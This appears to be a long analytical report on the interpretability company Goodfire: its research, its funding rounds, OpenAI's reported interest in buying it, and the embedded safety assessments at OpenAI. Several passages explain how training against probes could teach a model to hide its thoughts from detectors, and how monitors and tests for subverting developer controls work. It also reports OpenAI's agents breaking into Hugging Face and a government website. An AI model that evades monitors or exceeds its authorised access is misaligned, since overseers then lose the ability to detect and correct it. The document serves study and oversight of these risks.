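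The shape matters for steering. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at about (−0.90, 0.43). Steering in a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through (0.05, 0.22) at the halfway point, close to the centre of the circle, where the model represents no day. Going halfway along the circle instead leads to a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, which is the sensible answer. A dictionary could give each day its own feature, but it would then lose the fact that Tuesday is next to Monday.

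This could be one reason strong steering with features damages a model's answers, as in Goodfire's own test with the pirate feature. McGrath was cautious about the new direction, writing in his February essay that neural networks have a great deal of manifold structure which researchers "don't yet know how to characterize or exploit without substantial effort".

Nick Cammarata questioned the need for dictionaries in the October 2026 essay that contained his estimate for GPT-2 XL. He argued that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition. According to a summary by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata argued that neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts mostly have one central meaning with offshoots. One neuron, for example, first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, Cammarata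 estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of neurons) had one main job and another 7% had two related ones.

Some OpenAI staff greeted the essay as a historic breakthrough, while several interpretability researchers were much calmer. thezvi warned that the 90% figure could not be compared directly with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata had interpreted in 2023. According to Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda objected that a neuron for pointed objects could still be part of something dangerous in combination with one for socks. If Cammarata is right, though, researchers may not need a dictionary to separate concepts.

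### The Series B

On 5 February 2026, Goodfire announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised $150 million in its third round, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital, which had also taken part in the $50 million round, led the investment. DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt joined as new investors, and Menlo, Lightspeed, South Park Commons, Juniper Ventures and Wing Venture Capital invested again. Goodfire did not name Anthropic among the investors, although its list ended with "and others".

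Yan-David Erlich, the B Capital partner quoted in the announcement, had been chief operating officer of Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking AI experiments. He recalled thousands of teams from his time there that could monitor their models but "couldn't truly understand why their models behaved the way they did", according to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), whose headline misstates the $150 million sum. He was making a claim about demand, having sold tools to the likely customers.

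The table compares the reasons given for the three rounds. The reasons for the first two come partly from the announcements republished in 01net's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box of Generative AI* and SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025).

| Round | Lead investor's reason | Main support offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024, $7 million | Lightspeed: interpretability would be a basic building block for developers | The founders' careers and unnamed results from large laboratories |
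| April 2025, $50 million | Menlo: a team from OpenAI and DeepMind could open the black box for businesses | A statement from the Arc Institute and an endorsement by Anthropic's chief executive |
| February 2026, $150 million | B Capital: teams can track their models but can't explain them | Goodfire's own work on hallucinations and Alzheimer's disease |

By its third round, Goodfire was relying more on results, now mostly its own, and less on famous names. In its April 2025 announcement, Goodfire had credited its researchers with pioneering sparse autoencoders, but in February 2026 neither Goodfire nor Erlich mentioned the technique. The February announcement contained little for investors who had hoped mainly for better dictionaries.

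Outsiders could not yet check much of this evidence. On the day of the announcement, McGrath described the hallucination study as "forthcoming", and Prasad and colleagues released it in the following days. According to the study, about half of the improvement did not come from training. B Capital may have seen this detail privately, but Goodfire told the public that it had halved hallucinations before the study was available. The Alzheimer's finding had already been public for about a week.

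Some people in the AI safety community doubted that Goodfire's results explained its valuation. In a LessWrong discussion of the post *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, a commenter could not see where more than $1.2 billion of future profits would come from unless Goodfire helped to train the most advanced models. The post's author thought that scientific discoveries might be lucrative, but also that some investors would make very speculative bets on interpretability because Golden Gate Claude "seemed to impress a lot of VCs". The author had expected this effect to wear off before a Series B. Neither spoke for an investor, so these are informed guesses.

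### What customers bought

Goodfire had sold access to features by the token through Ember, but by 2026 it was selling its research tools and its staff's time. It described its platform as a "model design environment", with tools to examine a model and its data, change the model's behaviour and monitor it in use. Its researchers worked on the platform with a few clients and partners, including Microsoft and Mayo Clinic.

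Goodfire later opened the platform to more customers under the name Silico. The Cognitive Revolution described Silico as an AI research agent that the company had built for itself and then decided to sell for $1,000 a month. A thousand subscribers at that price would bring in $12 million a year, about 1% of the company's February valuation, so investors must be counting on larger contracts or on products that don't exist yet.

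Goodfire's customer project most informative about dictionary learning is a privacy filter for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Rakuten wanted to find names, addresses and similar details in users' messages before sending the messages to outside AI providers. The podcast Latent Space reported that Rakuten would not let Goodfire train on real customers' data, so the filter had to learn from invented messages and then work on real ones in English and Japanese.

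Goodfire found that probes built on autoencoder features handled the shift from synthetic to real messages better than the alternatives it tried, and also did better with non-English text and faulty labels. This contradicts the overall findings of the sparse-probing study by Kantamneni's group, which Goodfire cited in its account along with DeepMind's negative results. Both findings can be true, because Kantamneni's group averaged over many datasets, while a company choosing a method for one task only needs it to do best on that task. Latent Space's discussion was more mixed, and it included personal information among the tasks on which autoencoder features sometimes did worse than raw activations.

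Goodfire also reported that probes cost 10 to 500 times less than using a language model to judge each message, at similar accuracy. Probes cost less because a linear probe on an activation of 4,000 numbers needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, while running a large model needs billions. In the Rakuten work, a probe on a second model running alongside the main one scored 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted that second model for a judgement.

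In autumn 2026 Goodfire released a monitoring tool with Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. This tool also uses probes. Buyers of such a tool need to consider how often it raises false alarms as well as how many harmful requests it catches. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones out of 100,000. Only about 8% of its alarms will be real.

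A common remedy is to screen every request with a probe, which takes little compute, and have a language model check only the requests it flags. In the example, the language model would read 1,089 requests instead of 100,000. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reported that combining probes with a prompted model gave the best accuracy while using little compute, and that its findings had informed the probes now running in Gemini to catch misuse. Probes are therefore a proven product, which steering with features never was, but a large AI company can also build them itself.

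### The dispute over intentional design

On the day of the Series B, McGrath set out a plan he called intentional design. Developers today train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. He wanted them to see what a model was about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep.

His illustration used dictionary learning. Suppose a model trains on text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. It will get better at arithmetic and also start to talk like a pirate. For each autoencoder feature i, Goodfire calculated

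sᵢ = average over tokens of cᵢ (dᵢ · g)

Here c is the feature's strength, d is its direction, and g is the gradient, which measures how changes in the activation would affect the training loss. If an arithmetic feature has strength 1 and direction (1, 0), a pirate feature has strength 0.5 and direction (0, 1), and g is (2, 3), their scores are 2 and 1.5. The scores estimate how much a training step affects each feature, and the features' labels make the scores readable. A developer could then keep the arithmetic feature and discard the pirate feature.

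McGrath wrote that simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns another way to express the same thing. His principle was not to fight gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters. He said that algorithms following this principle existed, but did not describe them in the essay.

Critics called this kind of plan "the most forbidden technique". The LessWrong post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* warned that if developers detect bad thoughts inside a model and penalise them, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses, leaving developers with a model that looks safe and a detector that no longer works. Dario Amodei had given a similar warning in his 2025 essay. One reply to the post argued that choosing among parts of the gradient would help only if researchers understood every part,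 since the training pressure would otherwise move into the parts they did not understand.

Goodfire's technical answer was to design the training so that the model could not earn a better reward by changing its own activations to hide from the probes. In the hallucination study, the model in training wrote the text, a frozen copy of the original model processed it, and the reward probes read only the frozen copy's activations. The trained model could still have found wording that fooled the probes, which is a risk with any automatic grader.

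McGrath also proposed using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a final audit could use slower ones, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations. He admitted that all such solutions were "currently hypothetical", and that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models store concepts, so if one tool failed on a model, others might too.

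The hallucination study provides some evidence for Goodfire's position. After training, the researchers ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations and got essentially the same rates of successful corrections and retractions as with the frozen copy. Goodfire called this "only a first data point", which is fair, because the comparison used a single training run. It also concerned factual mistakes, which a model has no particular reason to hide, whereas the critics worry most about deception.

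Two other experiments are less encouraging, though neither shows a model learning to hide. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, researchers used autoencoder features from a robot-control model as a reward for choosing the robot's next movements. They easily found movements with a much higher reward, but the robot did not succeed more often because the features were a poor guide to success. The forum post *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* described a small test in which a model solved arithmetic problems and could cheat. Probes helped little because the cheating was obvious, and the subtler kind they might have caught almost never appeared.

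*It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, whose author had worked on such techniques, defended the research without claiming that the techniques were safe to use. It argued that training takes the easiest route, so a safeguard only has to be harder to break than the desired behaviour is to learn. It also argued that retraining the probe every 100 steps or so would be more dangerous than leaving it frozen, because retraining would push the model towards representations that no probe can detect. The test that critics wanted to protect might not work anyway, in the author's view, because it was unsettled whether interpretability was useful for auditing and no existing lie detector could be trusted.

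A commenter answered that AI companies tend to use whatever works unless someone proves it harmful, so a company that develops and sells the technique would shift the burden of proof onto everyone else. Another expected reinforcement learning to cause wider damage than ordinary training against a probe, since the model might learn to avoid probes in general. The author wanted researchers to test these claims.

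People also disagreed about whether Goodfire meant to sell the method to the leading laboratories. The post's author had talked to the company and was fairly sure this was not its main plan. But when Goodfire announced its Series B, it listed intentional design as the first of two uses for its platform and invited organisations interested in "custom, interpretable, frontier models" to get in touch. OpenAI later held talks with the company.

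## Security incidents, OpenAI's interest in Goodfire and embedded assessors, 2026

OpenAI held talks with Goodfire during a summer of security failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. A wave of admissions of similar incidents followed, including the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

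These events changed who wanted tools for understanding AI models. Until then, Goodfire's best-documented customers, such as Rakuten and Prima Mente, had wanted to filter text or learn about biology. Now a developer of the most advanced models was struggling to explain what its own models had done.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit also had difficulty investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also thought there was not yet a good way to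 oversee what many AI agents working together are doing and why.

Apollo Research, which had begun in 2023 with an agenda that was half interpretability, argued that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, and many risks depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. A model may also notice that it is being tested, which Chris Olah had given as a reason for interpretability in 2021. Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to do this work itself, but the Hugging Face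 attack is a good example of the problem it described.

None of these reasons depends on dictionary learning. OpenAI would have needed to explain its agents' behaviour whether or not sparse autoencoders worked.

### The reported talks about buying Goodfire

On 16 November 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer as staff scrambled to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

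The Chinese technology news site IT之家 summarised the rest of the account a day later. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said a senior OpenAI executive had proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. The companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

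IT之家 was repeating The Information's reporting, so it doesn't independently confirm the price or the managers' reasons. The blogger thezvi understood the report to mean that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. That may be right, but IT之家's summary doesn't make clear whether OpenAI made a formal offer or an executive only proposed a price. A high figure also helps Goodfire the next time it sells shares, whoever the sources were.

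If the figure is accurate, OpenAI was considering a deal that valued Goodfire at $5 billion or more, at least four times its February valuation of $1.25 billion. Investors in the February round paid $150 million for about 12% of the company. At $5 billion, their shares would have been worth about $600 million within a year.

The managers' reported reason makes commercial sense. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and Anthropic or Google would be unlikely to give a subsidiary of OpenAI access to theirs. Selling to OpenAI would therefore have lost Goodfire most of its other customers in that market. The reason is also financial, and thezvi invited readers to judge the managers' motives accordingly. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its directors could also have argued that its safety tools would do more good at several laboratories than at one. They may have done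 so, but IT之家 reported a different reason.

It is less clear what OpenAI wanted. The Information's newsletter *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was "particularly interested" in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. The best guess is that this refers to Cammarata's claim that most neurons in a language model have one main meaning, because that work was new and other researchers disputed it. If so, Altman was attracted by an argument that dictionaries are unnecessary, and OpenAI's interest owed little to Anthropic's method. But Cammarata also had a reputation inside OpenAI, where he had helped start the interpretability team, so Altman may have been interested in him as well as, or instead of, his findings.

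### Goodfire's agreement

On the day the talks became public, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four outside organisations would independently evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models (whether they behave as their developers intend). Each organisation has its own task and terms.

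| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI lets it see |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, including signals from inside models as they train |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, records of flagged behaviour and some researchers |
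| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |

Goodfire's task is the only one of the four that centres on interpretability. Its researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Goodfire calls the work model forensics, according to IT之家. It hopes that analysing a model's internal computations during training will reveal known risks and unusual behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss.

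Ordinary monitoring mostly covers what a model writes and does. Goodfire could run the same few thousand prompts through each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) and apply a probe for signs that the model thinks it is being tested. If the probe flagged 2% of prompts at one checkpoint and 15% at the next, while the model's answers looked the same, engineers would know which stretch of training to examine. OpenAI could do this with its own staff, but Goodfire has spent two years building software for it.

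OpenAI said Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work progresses. ITPro and IT之家 both described the role but did not report how long it would last, whether OpenAI would pay for it or who would decide what Goodfire could publish. Mother Jones called Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four and objected that "deep access" could mean almost anything.

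Using Goodfire's tools to improve alignment revives the dispute over training on interpretability. If OpenAI's researchers penalised whatever Goodfire's probes detect, the training would reward the model for fooling the probes, as critics have warned. Using the findings to track down bad training data is safer because it creates no such reward. OpenAI's choice between these methods will decide whether Goodfire's tools can still serve as a check on the finished model.

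### Transluce's agreement

Transluce published its terms in much more detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which some of the nonprofit's staff will work on site at OpenAI. They will review the tests OpenAI runs after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves towards users. Transluce wants to know how well those tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training in a way its developers did not intend.

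The staff will have access to a few of OpenAI's models, at least one of which exists only inside the company. They can review raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They can also read many transcripts from earlier training and testing, as well as safety case documents, in which a developer argues that a model is safe enough. They may run some of Transluce's own tools and tests. They can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

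Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI provides computing, devices and a place to work. Each person Transluce sends needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions:

- OpenAI receives the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if this meaningfully affected its conclusions.
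- Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI.

The second restriction matters more because it prevents Transluce from telling the public anything about unreleased models, and Apollo had argued that serious incidents arise long before release. Transluce's complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI describes as independent oversight. Transluce can also complain to the committee about access or redactions. Outsiders will not be able to tell whether the committee acted on the findings.

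The pilot uses Transluce's knowledge of evaluations more than its interpretability research, which fits the shift in its work since 2025. The two organisations plan to follow the pilot in early 2027 with an assessment of about eight weeks, which would have access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

### Apollo Research and METR

Apollo Research has the largest and longest of the assignments with published lengths. It said in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it would send six people for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward a model for subverting its developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Stating the claims in advance is useful because each could prove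 false.

Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to.

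METR will look for misbehaviour in a single reinforcement learning run, OpenAI's largest so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR's proposal, which called for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. The two have a preliminary agreement on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

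### Does the access match Altman's promise?

Transluce wrote that its access at OpenAI would go beyond what outside evaluators had generally had, but would be "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce was about to start work at OpenAI and had little reason to exaggerate the shortcomings of its own agreement, so its statement is the best evidence that OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised.

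Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which makes it hard for employees to raise a problem quietly.

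thezvi added that the pilots are short and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Mother Jones made a similar objection, that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the magazine disclosed, but the terms it cites come from OpenAI and the assessors themselves.

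Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired went further, arguing that the arrangement made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that external auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week there, and that he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given Altman's promise. The three have an obvious grievance, but they had also worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, so they know better than most people what outside investigators need. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired them for improperly sharing information with an outside safety partner. Fair or not, the firings may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

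Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, responded in writing that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and had chosen the ones that mattered most for checking its safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. OpenAI also linked the agreements to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary pledge by AI companies that includes independent assessments of their safety controls. The agreements may well satisfy that pledge, but thezvi noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September, and he suspected that the company was retreating from that promise.

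OpenAI's argument about standards is reasonable for a first attempt. Security is also a real constraint, because an outsider with an engineer's access could leak or damage a great deal. That explains why OpenAI would approve each person, but it is a weaker reason to ban publishing results about internal models, since Transluce could describe their behaviour in general terms without revealing how they work.

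The assessors mostly defended the pilots as a start. Apollo stressed its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". It had warned in September, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. It had also written that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo's own pilot falls short of that standard, and the word "towards" in its title suggests that Apollo knows this. Nathan Calvin called METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the collaborations reasonable if they lead to wider ones.

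### Anthropic as shareholder, OpenAI as client

thezvi wrote that Goodfire's role "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. The description fits the published facts. Goodfire uses its own commercial platform, mainly reports to the client's researchers and helps to fix the faults it finds. An outside engineering firm would do much the same. OpenAI had earlier written that third-party assessors give "additional protections against self-confirmation". Goodfire may well notice things that OpenAI's researchers miss, but the public gets that protection only if Goodfire can also publish what OpenAI would prefer to keep quiet.

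Apollo based many of its principles on auditing in other industries. Since 2002, US law has barred a listed company's auditor from selling it many kinds of consulting, because auditors are poor judges of their own advice. Goodfire would have a similar conflict if it helped OpenAI correct a model and later vouched for that model in public. OpenAI has not asked Goodfire to certify anything, so the problem is mostly the label, because readers who see four assessors listed as independent will tend to give them all the same weight.

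Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is the more unusual conflict, since Anthropic is one of OpenAI's main competitors, but the stake is tiny. If the $50 million round sold a fifth of the company, Anthropic's reported $1 million bought 0.4%. After dilution in the next round, that would be worth about $18 million if Goodfire were priced at $5 billion. Anthropic raises billions at a time and would hardly risk a scandal for that amount.

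Menlo Ventures, a large shareholder in Anthropic with a seat on Goodfire's board, has more at stake. Its director would normally see Goodfire's contracts and plans, though not OpenAI's checkpoints, and could benefit Menlo by helping Anthropic. Goodfire's researchers also have close professional ties to Anthropic's. Olah has commented on Goodfire drafts, and Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, has commented on Anthropic drafts. This is normal and useful in a small field, but it means that confidentiality depends heavily on researchers' discretion.

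Goodfire has a strong commercial reason to keep OpenAI's secrets, because it reportedly plans to sell to several developers, and none of them would give it access again after a leak. It also has little to gain from publishing embarrassing findings about potential customers, or about OpenAI, which could still buy it if the talks resume. Withheld findings seem to me a greater danger than leaks, because a leak would probably come out eventually, whereas nobody outside would notice a finding that Goodfire left unpublished.

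OpenAI's protocols for the assessments include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually limit how soon a person can move between an assessor and the company it assessed. These rules deal with individuals' conflicts and help less when the assessor itself has a conflict because of its shareholders, its hopes of further contracts or a possible sale.

Transluce also has ties to both companies, whose employees have donated to it, but it has no shares for OpenAI to buy and takes no fee from OpenAI. It also promised to list the requests that OpenAI turned down. If Goodfire published a similar list, along with the fee it receives from OpenAI and any right OpenAI has to block publication, outsiders could judge how far to trust its public findings.

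## How investors weigh results and reputation, and how other interpretability companies fared

Investors in Goodfire's first two rounds justified their decisions mainly by the people involved, and only third-round investors relied much on the company's own results. Research on venture capital suggests that this is normal, and helps explain why an investor might reasonably consider a famous name and when doing so is a mistake.

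### What early-stage investors respond to

Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms in 2015 and 2016 for *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (2019). The average firm considered about 100 companies for each one it backed. Asked for the most important factor in choosing, 47% of firms named the founding team and 37% named something about the business, such as its product or market. Among firms that invest only in young companies, 53% named the team.

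Many of these decisions are informal. Among early-stage firms, 48% said they often made gut decisions and 31% did not forecast a company's cash flows. Across all firms, only 10% of deals began with an approach from a company's management, while 31% came through professional networks and another 20% through other investors. These figures are self-reported, and response rates ranged from 37% among one business school's graduates to 4% on the largest mailing list.

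Healthcare investors were the main exception. Only 32% of them put the team first, and 55% chose a business factor. Gompers and colleagues thought this was because healthcare companies depend more on patents and other assets that remain when employees leave. An interpretability startup in 2024 had few such assets, since the best-known results were published and available to every competitor.

Surveys can't show whether investors act as they say they do. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws tested this in *Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (2017) with an experiment on AngelList, a website that matches startups with investors. AngelList regularly emailed investors about companies raising money. Each email gave the business idea and the sum the company wanted. It could also describe the founding team, the company's "traction" (such as sales or users) and its current investors. AngelList included each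 of these only if it was impressive enough, which for the team meant that founders had attended a top university such as Stanford or worked for a top employer such as Google.

The researchers randomly left out some of the information that had qualified. For a company with a strong team and good traction, a third of the recipients might see both, a third only the team and a third only the traction. Since the rest of the email was the same, any difference in response came from the missing item. *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, a working paper by Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2014), reports that in the summer of 2013 AngelList sent 16,981 emails about 21 startups to 4,494 investors. The investors opened nearly half of the emails and clicked through to the company's profile in 16.5% of those they opened.

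Information about the team raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points. Information about traction raised it by 1.6 points and about current investors by 1.0, but neither effect was statistically significant. The estimates for team and traction are close, so the experiment is better evidence that the team matters than that traction does not. Investors who had never made an investment responded to all three kinds of information, while experienced investors responded only to the team. Bernstein and colleagues cite the inexperienced investors' response as evidence that the traction details were informative.

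A click is only weak evidence that an investor will invest, although interested investors were about 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to do so. The emails contained no scientific results, and traction is only roughly equivalent to them. The "team" information is more useful for understanding interpretability funding, because AngelList showed investors the names of well-known institutions, much as Lightspeed did when describing Goodfire's founders.

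Investors may care about a startup's team because good people choose good ideas, or because they carry ideas out well. Bernstein told Zimmerman (2015, *Shai Bernstein*) that investors who specialize in a startup's field can judge the idea for themselves, yet they responded to the team as strongly as other investors did. He concluded that the ability to execute probably matters in its own right.

The experiment also shows how misleading ordinary funding data can be. When the researchers looked only at the emails AngelList would have sent anyway, the apparent effect of the team doubled to 4.6 points and that of traction rose to 3.7. Strong teams also tend to have strong ideas, so the effects of each are hard to separate. It is similarly hard to separate the effects of the Goodfire founders' reputations, research skills and connections.

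### What a well-known partner adds

Anthropic's $1 million was a small part of Goodfire's second round, but a well-known shareholder can help a company beyond the money it invests. In *Interorganizational Endorsements And The Performance Of Entrepreneurial Ventures*, Stuart, Hoang and Hybels (1999) studied venture-backed biotechnology companies, whose science was also hard for outsiders to judge. Those with prominent partners or corporate shareholders went public sooner and at higher valuations than comparable companies without them.

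The effect of having a respected shareholder depended heavily on a company's age. Chicago Booth's *Building a Name* compares two companies from a sample of 301. Invitron was less than three years old when it went public, and the researchers estimated that having Monsanto as a shareholder raised its market value by 91%. Cytogen was six years old, so investors could already judge it on its own record. The researchers estimated that its similarly respected shareholder, American Cyanamid, added less than 1%.

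Goodfire was about ten months old when it announced Anthropic's investment, so if the pattern holds outside biotechnology, the endorsement came when it would help most. But prominent partners may choose better companies, and they also provide practical help, such as a drug company's sales staff. The study controlled for other characteristics but, unlike an experiment, could not rule out that these factors explain the pattern.

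For *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors’ Reputation?*, Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues ran an experiment with AngelList's job site, which randomly varied whether job seekers were told that a startup had a top-tier investor or had recently raised money. The same startup attracted significantly more interest when job seekers were told about the top-tier investor, especially if it was at an early stage. News of recent funding made no difference. The extra interest did not come from weaker candidates.

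This matters in interpretability, where skilled researchers are scarce. If a famous investor helps a company hire some of them, the company will probably produce better research, which the next investor can cite. A year or two later, funding that was first based on reputation can look as if it was based on results.

Status also affects how often scientists cite one another's papers. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, studied citations to biologists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious appointment. They counted citations only to papers published before the appointment, since it could not have improved those papers. They compared each paper with a similar one from the same journal, with the same early citations, by a scientist who had not received the appointment. According to MIT News, the study covered 3,636 pairs, and the appointment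 raised citations by 12%.

Azoulay said the effect was not "overwhelming". It was nearly twice as large for papers in lower-profile journals, and larger for papers in new areas of science, where readers had less information to judge them by. Azoulay and colleagues also found that comparing scientists without matching their individual papers greatly overstated the effect. So part of a famous laboratory's apparent advantage usually comes from better work.

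Interpretability has one rough example of two groups getting different credit for similar results. Lightspeed credited "major AI labs" with the progress but left out Cunningham's group, whose findings were similar to Anthropic's first ones. Anthropic's work was more thorough, though, and by 2024 it was on a far larger model, so the difference in credit was not due to status alone.

### When reputation is evidence

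A laboratory's reputation is evidence about a new result when it rests on something else, such as earlier findings that have held up, which make the new one more likely to hold up too. An investor who counts both a result and an opinion based only on that result is mistakenly counting the same information twice.

Bayes' rule shows the difference. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

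new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the method works ÷ chance of the evidence if it doesn't)

Suppose an investor thinks a method has a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, of beating simpler ones at something customers want. Then a good paper appears, of a kind that is three times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. The odds rise to 3 to 4, or about a 43% chance.

Then a well-known scientist endorses the method. If she has tested it on her own models, and would endorse 60% of methods that work but only 30% of those that don't, her endorsement doubles the odds that it works to 6 to 4, or 60%. If she has only read the same paper, she would endorse the method 84% of the time if it works and 80% if it doesn't, because the paper looks equally good to her in both cases. Her endorsement then raises the odds by only 5%, to 3.15 to 4, or about 44%.

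The error grows with the number of endorsers. If an investor treats five people who have read the paper as independent testers, the investor becomes 96% confident, although nobody has tested anything since the paper came out. Economists call a related pattern an information cascade, in which each investor follows the earlier ones instead of relying on their own information. In the AngelList experiment, experienced investors did not respond significantly to the names of current investors, so they did not seem prone to cascades, at least when they first looked at a startup.

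Menlo's case for Goodfire's second round came close to counting the same evidence twice. It presented Anthropic's support as a reason for confidence, although Anthropic had written the best-known papers itself. The support was still some evidence, because Anthropic knew things that outsiders did not, including unpublished experiments and the quality of Goodfire's researchers. But it was informative only if Anthropic would have refused to back a worse company, and $1 million was a cheap way for Anthropic to stay in touch with a promising group, even one that it thought would probably fail.

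Bad results work the same way. If the negative studies of early 2025, taken together, were three times as likely if the method doesn't work as if it does, they would cancel the good paper's effect and bring the chance back to 20%. An investor who had wrongly doubled the odds for the scientist's endorsement would still be at 33%. Dividing the odds by three for each of the three studies would be just as wrong, because the studies were not independent, and it would leave a chance of less than 3%.

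### Three different bets

Someone who buys shares in an interpretability company is betting both that its method works and that they can sell the shares for more than they paid. A donor is betting that AI will become safer. The investor could profit even if AI doesn't become safer, or lose money even if it does.

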